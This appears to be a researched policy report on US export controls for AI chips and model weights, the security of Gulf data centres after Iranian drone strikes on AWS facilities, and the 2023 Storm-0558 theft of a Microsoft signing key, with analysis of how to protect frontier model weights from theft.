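A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supplied the missing standard in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured ones. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the system to rationing in the First World War. The United States and 18 other countries had almost free access, dozens of others, including the UAE, had a national quota, and restricted countries had no access.

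Validated end users could go well beyond the quota, and BIS now offered two kinds of this status. A company based in the favoured group could apply to be a universal validated end user, which would let it build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company from elsewhere, such as G42, could apply for national status, which covered one country and depended on an arrangement between its government and Washington.

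The conditions for both were far more specific than those of October 2024.

| Area | What an applicant described in October 2024 | What BIS required in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Guards, monitoring and access rules at each site | No windows in server areas; constant patrols, or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response; parts of a US military building standard; procedures to prevent seizure of the chips |
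| Computer systems | Plans for cybersecurity, logging and account management | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine more; detection of tampering; a yearly outside assessment |
| Model weights | Nothing specific | Storage on devices that no other organisation uses; capped output rates; access through a narrow interface |
| Staff | A vetting plan and access policies | Vetting of everyone with access; no one who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country; a programme against insider threats |
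| Supply chain | A plan to keep out Chinese equipment and suppliers | Proof of no dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from restricted countries; a chain of custody in transit; losses reported within 30 days |
| Customers | Current and potential customers | No training of the largest models for companies from outside the favoured group; no service to restricted countries' armed forces or spies |
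| Ownership | Company structure and ties to governments | A review of foreign influence; disclosure of stakes held from restricted countries |
| Records and inspection | Twice-yearly reports; on-site reviews | Twice-yearly chip counts for each site; records kept for five years; BIS audits of records and buildings; a duty to report any failure |

FedRAMP High is the strictest baseline in the US government's programme for approving unclassified cloud services. Each year an assessor accredited under that programme would have to attest that the data centre complied, and BIS could see the result. Only firms that had already taken a cloud provider through a FedRAMP High assessment qualified as assessors. The rule came closest to testing a site as an attacker would in one of the nine additional controls, which calls for testers to try to get past the physical defences at a building's entrances.

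BIS also acknowledged that one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the chips or run the software. The owner of the chips had to apply. If another company operated them, it needed its own authorisation, and BIS could demand written assurances from the other companies involved. A landlord that had no contract with any tenant might therefore have had to answer to the US government. The requirement to prevent seizure of the chips is also unusual, because the host government is the most likely to seize them. BIS did not explain what an operator could do if that government tried to take them by force.

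The conditions on model weights addressed theft most directly. An operator had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send data, and cap it at that rate. If the whole model could still be sent out within six months at the capped rate, the only permitted connection was a narrow programming interface that the operator had reviewed for ways of extracting the model. For a two-terabyte model, this stricter rule would apply from about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home broadband line. Almost any useful connection to a large model would therefore have needed the narrow interface.

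RAND lists this kind of restricted interface at SL3, the level meant to stop well-known criminal groups and insiders. The rule did not require confidential computing or hardware-enforced limits on output, both of which RAND adds at SL4. A site that met all the rule's conditions would have been much better protected than an ordinary commercial data centre, but still short of what RAND recommends against leading state-sponsored groups.

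### The control on exporting weights

The Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of model weights, which US rules had not covered when Microsoft announced its investment in G42. The restriction applied to closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a rough proxy for ability. It chose this threshold because developers had already stored smaller models around the world, and because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

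BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a thief would have no reason to steal it. The control applied to some models trained outside the United States on chips made with American technology. BIS justified the control's strictness by pointing out that a thief who steals the weights once can copy them and send them anywhere at once.

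BIS would refuse licences for most destinations by default. As an exception, companies based in the favoured group could keep controlled weights in any unrestricted country if the site met the conditions on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff.

Under this rule, an American company such as Microsoft could have run a controlled model in a data centre it operated in Abu Dhabi, once the site met the security standard. G42 would have needed a licence to receive the same model's weights, and BIS expected to refuse it. Neither limit affected customers in the UAE who only sent questions to a model stored elsewhere.

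On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of it by 15 May 2025, and with the main security conditions, which covered baseline security, cybersecurity and staff, by 15 January 2026.

### Whether BIS ever approved a data centre

BIS probably never approved a data centre under the programme, although the evidence is circumstantial. The list it published on the programme's first day, in October 2024, contains only older approvals for companies in China and India, as would be expected that early. BIS did not expect many applications, and its paperwork estimate assumed ten.

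The chips that later went to the Gulf did so under separate approvals that Microsoft, G42 and Humain obtained outside the programme, although BIS had designed it for applicants like them. An approval under the programme somewhere else remains possible, but it can have had little practical effect, because the region's largest buyers did not need it.

### The list of approved users in the UAE

On 14 July 2026 BIS published a rule to reward the UAE for its military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the rule keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts users on an approved list.

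The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 are on it for 270 days, until early April 2027. A shipment needs no licence if its final recipient and all end users are on the list. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS will look favourably on licence applications that involve it.

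To stay on the list after the 270 days, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. Becoming U.S. companies might bring them more firmly under US law and make it easier for the US government to punish them, but it would not improve the security of their data centres.

Other companies in the UAE can apply. BIS decides case by case, according to American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It must decide within 30 days and consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. It does not have to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped to review applicants under the 2024 programme.

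Compliance in export control usually means knowing one's customers, keeping records and preventing goods from reaching the wrong people. A reviewer could read the term more broadly and ask about firewalls and staff vetting, but does not have to. The applicant's record is useful evidence of its past conduct. G42, for example, could point to the Huawei equipment that it removed. But a company's record shows only the problems that somebody has noticed, so it may not include intrusions by a competent intelligence service, which tries to avoid detection.

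The exemption also had a weak legal basis for the most powerful chips. BIS changed the regulation only for a less powerful category. For the top category, which includes Nvidia's H100, it relied on a statement in the rule's introduction that it would not enforce the licence requirement against approved users. This was because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule but had not formally repealed it.

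### The rule on remote users

The third change came from concern about Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is based in a restricted country or has its ultimate parent there, wherever the chips are going. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported suspicions that Chinese AI companies had bought high-end Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still fully in force.

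That guidance covered buying chips, but a Chinese developer could also rent them from a local company that had bought them legally. This was similar to Gallagher's fear about Huawei and G42's cloud.

The government responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also stated, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

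According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in or owned from restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. If an operator networks several data centres so that they work as one, their TPP is added together.

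The rule also applies when a data centre that obtained its chips for other customers later rents them to Chinese customers. It covers whoever holds the chips at that point, even a company that had no part in the original export. Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

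The exporter's duty depends on what it knows, so in practice it has to ask each data centre operator who its customers are and where their parent companies are based. Operators have a similar problem with their tenants, which may be subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

BIS added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. In the UAE, end-use controls still apply despite the July exemption, so G42 would need a licence to give Chinese companies more than the threshold. Axios' sources said the terms for chips Microsoft imported earlier were stricter and barred any access by people from embargoed countries.

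### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a chip's TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers also advertise speeds for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips many of the zeros, but BIS ignores those speeds.

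The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without this shortcut. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

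| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026: use by companies from restricted countries, for one data centre or a linked group | 12 million | 760 |
| Diffusion Rule: small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: quota for one middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one national validated end user in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
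| Diffusion Rule: the same user in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS set the allowances for national validated end users so that their data centres would stay about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The November threshold is far lower. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for training, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. A Chinese company that stayed under the threshold could not train a frontier model at one site in any useful time. It could rent several hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites without anyone needing a licence, but training a single model across them would be hard.

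Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a two-terabyte model, and 750 can hold 30 copies. This hardly matters for denying computing power to Chinese developers, but it limits what the rule can do about theft, because someone who had stolen a model of that size could run it on a few dozen rented chips, far below the threshold.

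### What remains on resistance to intruders

As the law firms describe them, neither the July rule nor the November rule sets a technical security standard. Officials can still raise security when they consider a UAE company's application or attach conditions to an individual licence. Such conditions are usually secret, as they were for Microsoft and G42.

The July rule also removed licence requirements where they might have done the most to protect model weights. The American companies on the UAE list are the most likely to hold valuable models there, and BIS can no longer make security a condition of each new shipment to them. The conditions on chips that Microsoft had already imported presumably still apply.

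In November BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It appears to have removed the validated end user programme for data centres as well. No dedicated US export control now limits where an American company may store a closed model, or makes its choice of country conditional on the site's security.

A January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China itself contains a clearer remnant of the security requirements. The text in the Federal Register requires the recipient to check its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must verify physical security and limits on the transfer of model weights. Under the published text, "unauthorized" users include parties already under US export restrictions, so the customer checks, at least,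 are meant to keep banned companies off the chips and would not protect another company's model from a spy.

Customer checks, if good enough, can stop a front company from renting chips under a false name. But an honest customer would pass every check even if an intruder were using its machines, as Google suspects happened to UNC6508's victims.

### Trusted companies or a published standard

Companies had good reason to complain about the Diffusion Rule. A universal validated end user had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. Under the July rule, a UAE company can apply and get an answer in 30 days. Half a year is a long wait when a faster generation of chips may arrive within a year or two, and customers tired of waiting can turn to Chinese suppliers. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies,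 accepted that export controls matter for national security. According to Morrison Foerster, the industry and American allies nevertheless protested against the rule's effects.

BIS had conceded part of this argument in the Diffusion Rule, where it wrote that American developers might need large groups of chips abroad to keep their lead and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well.

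There are also reasons to trust named companies. The eight American firms on the UAE list have assets and executives within reach of US courts, and much of their business depends on the US government's goodwill. They also have commercial reasons to protect their own models, and they can adapt faster than regulators can update a rule. For example, the January 2025 conditions cite version 1.0 of a set of goals from the US cybersecurity agency, but AI agents have since made skilled attacks available to many more people.

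However, a company's reputation is weak evidence that a particular building abroad is secure. Even if Microsoft is careful, its landlord's contractor may not be. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS could ask for evidence from the other companies at the site, whereas the July list only names the company that receives or uses the chips. A reputable company can also have security failures of its own, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed.

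A published standard would also be useful outside government. A model developer could write it into a contract and ask for the assessor's report. A smaller company in the UAE would know what to build before applying, which is not clear from the phrase "compliance capabilities". BIS could cite a specific failure when withdrawing an approval, and rivals could see that the decision was not favouritism. The January 2025 standard would still have had the usual limits of an audit, and attackers can also read a published standard.

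The two approaches are easier to combine than the history suggests. The Diffusion Rule included both security conditions and worldwide quotas, and the administration dropped both when it abandoned the rule. It could have dropped the quotas and kept the conditions on model weights, which applied only to the most powerful closed models. It could also have approved trusted companies within 30 days and given them a year to produce an outside assessment. That would have added little delay and given BIS a reason to withdraw approval from any company that failed the assessment.

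How much was lost depends on which danger matters more. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips, the November rule is better targeted than worldwide quotas because it focuses on the customers that worry Washington. But it does almost nothing to prevent the theft of a model from a data centre whose customers are all legitimate. A developer that wants dedicated storage, capped output rates or vetted staff at a site abroad now has to obtain them by contract.

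## The Abu Dhabi AI campus after Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Its data centres would draw up to 5 gigawatts of electricity, which would make it the largest AI campus outside the United States. Less than ten months later, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and in April 2026 Iran threatened to destroy the first part of the campus. The threat of bombardment also makes a site harder to protect from hackers and spies.

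### Who builds, runs and uses the campus

G42 is building the 10-square-mile campus and will operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use its computing power.

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster. According to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*, G42 leads construction, OpenAI and Oracle manage operations, Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. Khazna, G42's data-centre developer, is constructing the buildings. The first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters estimate repeated in Thubron's (2026) *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center*. Reuters puts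 the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. That figure is only a rough guide, because the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave almost the same figure for the entire campus in January, according to Cabral's (2026) *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*.

The two governments promised strict measures to keep chips, and access to them, from the wrong people, and better checks on customers. G42's compliance system for American technology is meant to deliver much of this. Cisco contributes "zero-trust" security, in which every user and device must prove its identity for each connection, even from inside the network. This makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to move to the next, if the operators configure it well. The governments' promises, like the known safeguards at Microsoft's sites, mostly concern who may use the chips.

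### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, what Amazon Web Services (AWS) at first called "objects" hit one of its data centres in the UAE and started a fire. According to 404 Media, the fire department cut off the mains power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

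By 3 March AWS had confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had exploded near one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Water from the firefighting added to the damage.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centres that back one another up. This works well when a fire or power cut disables one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes impaired two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the standard recovery plans failed. The third zone kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on the damaged zones. Customers were responsible for any backups in another region.

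The damage in Bahrain at first affected one zone. AWS advised customers to leave, and most did so before April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. Customers who were still there could no longer move out. MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on AWS, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that it could not change, move, back up or restore its workloads in Bahrain.

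On 15 September, AWS gave up trying to recover some customer data in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

| Location | Early March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Running, with some services failing | AWS still working on recovery |
| UAE, zone 2 | Badly impaired after a direct hit and fire | Data stored only there lost |
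| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired | AWS still working on recovery |
| Bahrain | One facility damaged | Data stored only in the region lost |

AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. This admission probably gives customers better evidence of the design's limits than an audit of the buildings would have. The outages affected some banks in the region but, unlike some earlier AWS software failures noted by Fortune (2026), did not spread around the world.

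### Iran's threat and the new plan

In early April Iran's armed forces released a video that zoomed in on Stargate UAE from space. A spokesman threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. No strike on Stargate UAE followed. But the video showed that Iran knew or had guessed the campus's location, which the companies had not made public. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

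On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans (published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Reuters cited six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres around the country. The first phase would go ahead on the original site with extra protection from air attack. Officials were considering underground halls, and perhaps chambers inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Other likely additions included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan.

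G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE. Neither reply contradicts the report, since the first phase can stay on schedule while the government changes its plans for the rest. The UAE's ambassador in Washington had said in May that his country would "close the gaps that were exposed", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

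Construction has continued. Khazna executive Greg Jasmin said in August that the war had caused no delays and that all of the company's existing data centres had stayed online. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished by October. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that the company had signed no lease.

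OpenAI hasn't left the UAE, though. On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements. One covers a system, already in use for food imports, that helps officials check permit applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the system runs on chips inside the UAE through OpenAI's "local inference service". This is further evidence that proprietary model weights are in the country, but the chips might be in a building unrelated to the campus.

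### How physical danger weakens cyber protection

The documented attacks on Amazon's data centres were physical, and AWS attributed the failures to physical damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned of a higher risk of Iran-linked cyber attacks as the conflict escalated, according to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026). This general warning is not evidence of a break-in at a Gulf data centre or one of its suppliers, but hackers could benefit from the strikes even if they had no part in them.

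Spreading the computing across several sites would give hackers more to attack. Five sites need ten links if each connects directly to every other, and each site that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights. Operators can encrypt the links so that tapping a cable yields little, but they then have to maintain the encryption equipment and keys at both ends. Dispersal also complicates egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a site. Sites that train a model together must exchange data far faster than a strict cap would allow, so the cap has to apply to data leaving the group instead. An intruder at the weakest site may then be able to pull weights from the others without being limited by the cap.

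Separate accounts and keys for each site would contain much of this risk. The buildings' own systems may be harder to separate. Khazna uses a single AI-powered platform to monitor energy, cooling and security, and its operations team grew from 20 people to more than 230 in under a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). A central team can respond quickly in an emergency, but Khazna has had to vet many new people in a short time. An intruder in a shared platform might also learn about many sites at once, or disrupt them if the platform can also issue commands.

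Concrete and interceptors don't stop cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that an attack on cooling or power controls can disable the same machines as a missile while leaving less evidence of who did it. The extra backup power and cooling in the UAE's plan would protect against a bomb that destroys one set of equipment, but would also add controllers for hackers to attack. Air defences also need crews, probably from the host country's armed forces, working close to the buildings.

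Evacuating data in a hurry creates different risks. The day after the first strikes, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) told customers of one of its services to restore their backups in another region, ideally in Europe. Later in March, Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access* (2026) recommended Europe or India. This was sensible advice, but a tenant that needs to rescue two terabytes will probably lift a strict egress limit, which would hold up the transfer for weeks. At one gigabyte a second, it would take 33 minutes. With the limit lifted, a thief's transfer looks much like legitimate ones. The copies may also arrive in a new account with hastily written access rules.

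A model developer can avoid most of this by keeping a master copy of its weights at home and never evacuating the copies abroad. It would still have to move work that exists only at the site, such as a half-finished training run or a model adapted to a local customer's data. That work needs an encrypted backup and a destination secured in advance. Customers of the Bahrain region had roughly a month between the first damage and the loss of the region, and a developer can't count on having that long.

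After an attack, firefighters need access quickly, followed by structural engineers, electricians and salvage crews, and they may not have been vetted. With the power off, cameras and electronic locks may stop working once their batteries run out. Administrators elsewhere may use emergency accounts that bypass the usual approvals. Monitoring can also fail. Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* reproduces AWS's March notice, which lists CloudWatch, the service customers use to monitor their systems, among those with higher error rates. Tenants moving data in a hurry were therefore less able to see what was happening to it.

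After a fire, a damaged server may still contain readable drives. AWS said it could not restore access to the lost data, but someone else might still be able to recover some of it from the wreckage. If the drives were encrypted and the keys were stored elsewhere, a thief would get nothing useful from them. An operator also has to account for every drive and chip in the debris, since a working chip recorded as destroyed would be easy to smuggle out.

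The best protection for model weights at a site that may be lost is a way to erase the encryption keys quickly. The operator encrypts every stored copy of the weights, keeps the keys outside the country, and issues them to the site for short periods. In an emergency, the operator stops renewing the keys and destroys any local copies of them. This makes the encrypted drives unreadable without anyone having to reach them. Running machines still have decrypted weights in memory, so someone must also shut them down, ideally with a remote command that works when the main network does not.

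This makes the site more fragile in other ways. A cut cable could stop it from renewing its keys, which would shut down an undamaged data centre. If the operator also destroys the keys to data with no backup elsewhere, the loss is as permanent as the one in Bahrain. An attacker who could fake the alarm might cause that loss without launching a strike. A developer can reasonably erase the keys at the first sign of an attack if they protect copies of weights that it also holds at home, but it should be much slower to erase the keys to a customer's only records.

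### Whether frontier computing belongs abroad

The war intensified an existing debate over whether American companies should put their most advanced computing abroad. The case in favour rests mainly on electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from a project that Google's charitable arm supports, reports that connecting a large data centre to the American grid can take years and that some states are moving towards bans on new ones. Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and money. If chips would otherwise sit idle in America for lack of power, a site in Abu Dhabi could allow companies to develop better models sooner. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to develop secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States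 in computing power.

Keeping a model in the United States does not by itself protect it from spying. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, spent a year studying American data centres and concluded that even the most advanced ones under construction were probably vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

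Opponents can reply that a site abroad has these weaknesses and several more. The host government can compel disclosure under its own laws, and it gains leverage over American companies that have spent billions on buildings they cannot move. Lawfare points out that American regulators, who could set standards for staff screening and hardware checks at home, have no jurisdiction there. The site could also be attacked in a war. Brookings argues that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data centre's physical safety, and doubts that hardening would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. Distance gives sites in the United States a good deal of protection from such weapons.

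The electricity argument is also weaker than it looks, because the United States, despite its delays, connects new data centres to power faster than most countries, according to Brookings. The other common argument is proximity to users, which speeds up responses from finished models but does not help with training, when no users are waiting for an answer. The US government emphasised this proximity, noting that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

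Brookings wants governments to decide which workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. That seems better than a general rule for or against hosting them abroad. It is reasonable to run a model in Abu Dhabi for local customers if its developer could tolerate its theft and keeps a master copy at home. The case for training a frontier model there, or for storing the weights of an unreleased one, is much weaker. The developer would be relying on the host government's goodwill and air defences, as well as its own security, for work it could do elsewhere if it could find the electricity.

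## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key and the US government's review

In May and June 2023, a China-linked group called Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, by forging logins with a signing key stolen from Microsoft. The group did not have to enter any of the data centres where the email was stored. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, spent seven months on it.

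### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to a cloud service, a login server checks who they are and issues a token, a small piece of data that their browser then presents to the provider's other services. The login server signs each token with a secret key. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by storm season* explains that any other server can then check the signature without keeping a list of genuine tokens. But those servers will trust any token with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can write a token for any user the key covers, without knowing that user's password.

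The stolen key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts. Accounts for government departments and companies used a separate system with its own keys. At customers' request, Microsoft had created one place where their software could look up both sets of keys, but it had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The key and this flaw together let the intruders open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

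Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Its system for organisations already replaced keys automatically, but Microsoft had not extended this to the consumer system or set up an alert for keys that were too old.

### How the State Department noticed

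Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000. Google has linked at least one entity associated with Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The intruders in that campaign studied how their targets managed login keys.

The first known access to a mailbox in 2023 was on 15 May. Logs were usually kept for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. Besides the 22 organisations, the intruders got into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. They read the email of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and of the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, at a time when the Secretary of State was about to visit Beijing.

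On 15 June the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its email. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. It checked a log of mailbox access for applications behaving abnormally. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft that day. The department told the FBI that the access had begun on 13 June, so it detected the intruders within about three days, though they had already been reading other victims' email for a month.

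Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or infected the department's devices. On 26 June it realised that the intruders were using tokens that its login system had never issued, signed with a Microsoft key. By the following day it had blocked the key. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested that the fix had worked. Microsoft (2023) disclosed the intrusion on 11 July.

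The State Department could see the mailbox log because it paid for Microsoft's premium government licence. Few, if any, of the other victims did. Microsoft switched the log on for the Commerce Department after warning it on 23 June, but the log only recorded activity from then on. Microsoft first dated the intrusion at Commerce to 21 June, then revised the date to 6 June after finding logs of its own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity. Making the log free would have given these victims only limited help, since the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied it in detail. The State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes.

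### The Board's inquiry

According to Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, a 2021 executive order created the Board, modelled on the body that investigates American transport accidents. It had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, and only the president, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the director of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, could assign it a case (Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Eight federal officials and four people from outside government took part in the Microsoft review. They gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, three rival cloud providers, several victims, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and private security firms. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review.

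The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based these conclusions on the many ordinary measures that would have stopped the intrusion, limited it or made it easier to detect.

| Microsoft's practice | What the Board recommended | Likely effect on this intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing consumer keys by hand, then not at all | Automatic replacement, for example monthly | The 2016 key would have been useless in 2023 |
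| One key for all consumer accounts | Separate keys for separate customers | A stolen key would have exposed far fewer accounts |
| Accepting a token on its signature alone | Checking it against a record of tokens issued | Exchange Online could have rejected the forgeries |
| Different software for checking tokens in different services | The same software everywhere | Less chance of one service accepting the wrong key |
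| Tokens that worked for anyone holding them | Tokens tied to one session or request | Investigators could have ruled out stolen tokens sooner |
| Too little protection for stored keys | Isolated storage, in special hardware where practical | The key would have been harder to steal |

Each of these measures was already used by at least one large provider. Wherever it could, Google recorded the tokens it issued and rejected any others. Amazon gave each user separate credentials, from which it derived signatures that each authorised only one action. Oracle gave each customer its own pair of keys. These examples are good evidence that Microsoft could have done better with existing technology. They are weaker evidence that the other providers were secure, because the Board learned about their systems mainly from the companies themselves, which had reason to want to look good beside Microsoft.

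The Board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) attributed the theft to a signing system crash in April 2021. Microsoft said the automatic snapshot of the system's memory had wrongly included the key and had ended up on a corporate network where Storm-0558 controlled an engineer's account. The security firm Wiz praised Microsoft's openness but thought the explanation raised as many questions as it answered (Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*).

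Soon after publishing, Microsoft realised it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board this in November, and argued that the errors were "not material". It told the public only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would. The errors mattered to customers because if Microsoft didn't know how the thieves had got the key, it couldn't be sure it had closed the route they used. Without an inquiry, customers might have believed the original explanation for much longer.

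Of the Board's 25 recommendations, the first was that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a dated plan for reforming security across the company. The Board also suggested holding back new features until security had improved substantially. It asked all cloud providers to:

- give customers logs of every access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months;
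- log every access to signing keys, and keep those logs until at least two years after the key expires;
- report suspected state-linked intrusions to the US government even when no law requires it;
- correct their public statements promptly when they turn out to be wrong.

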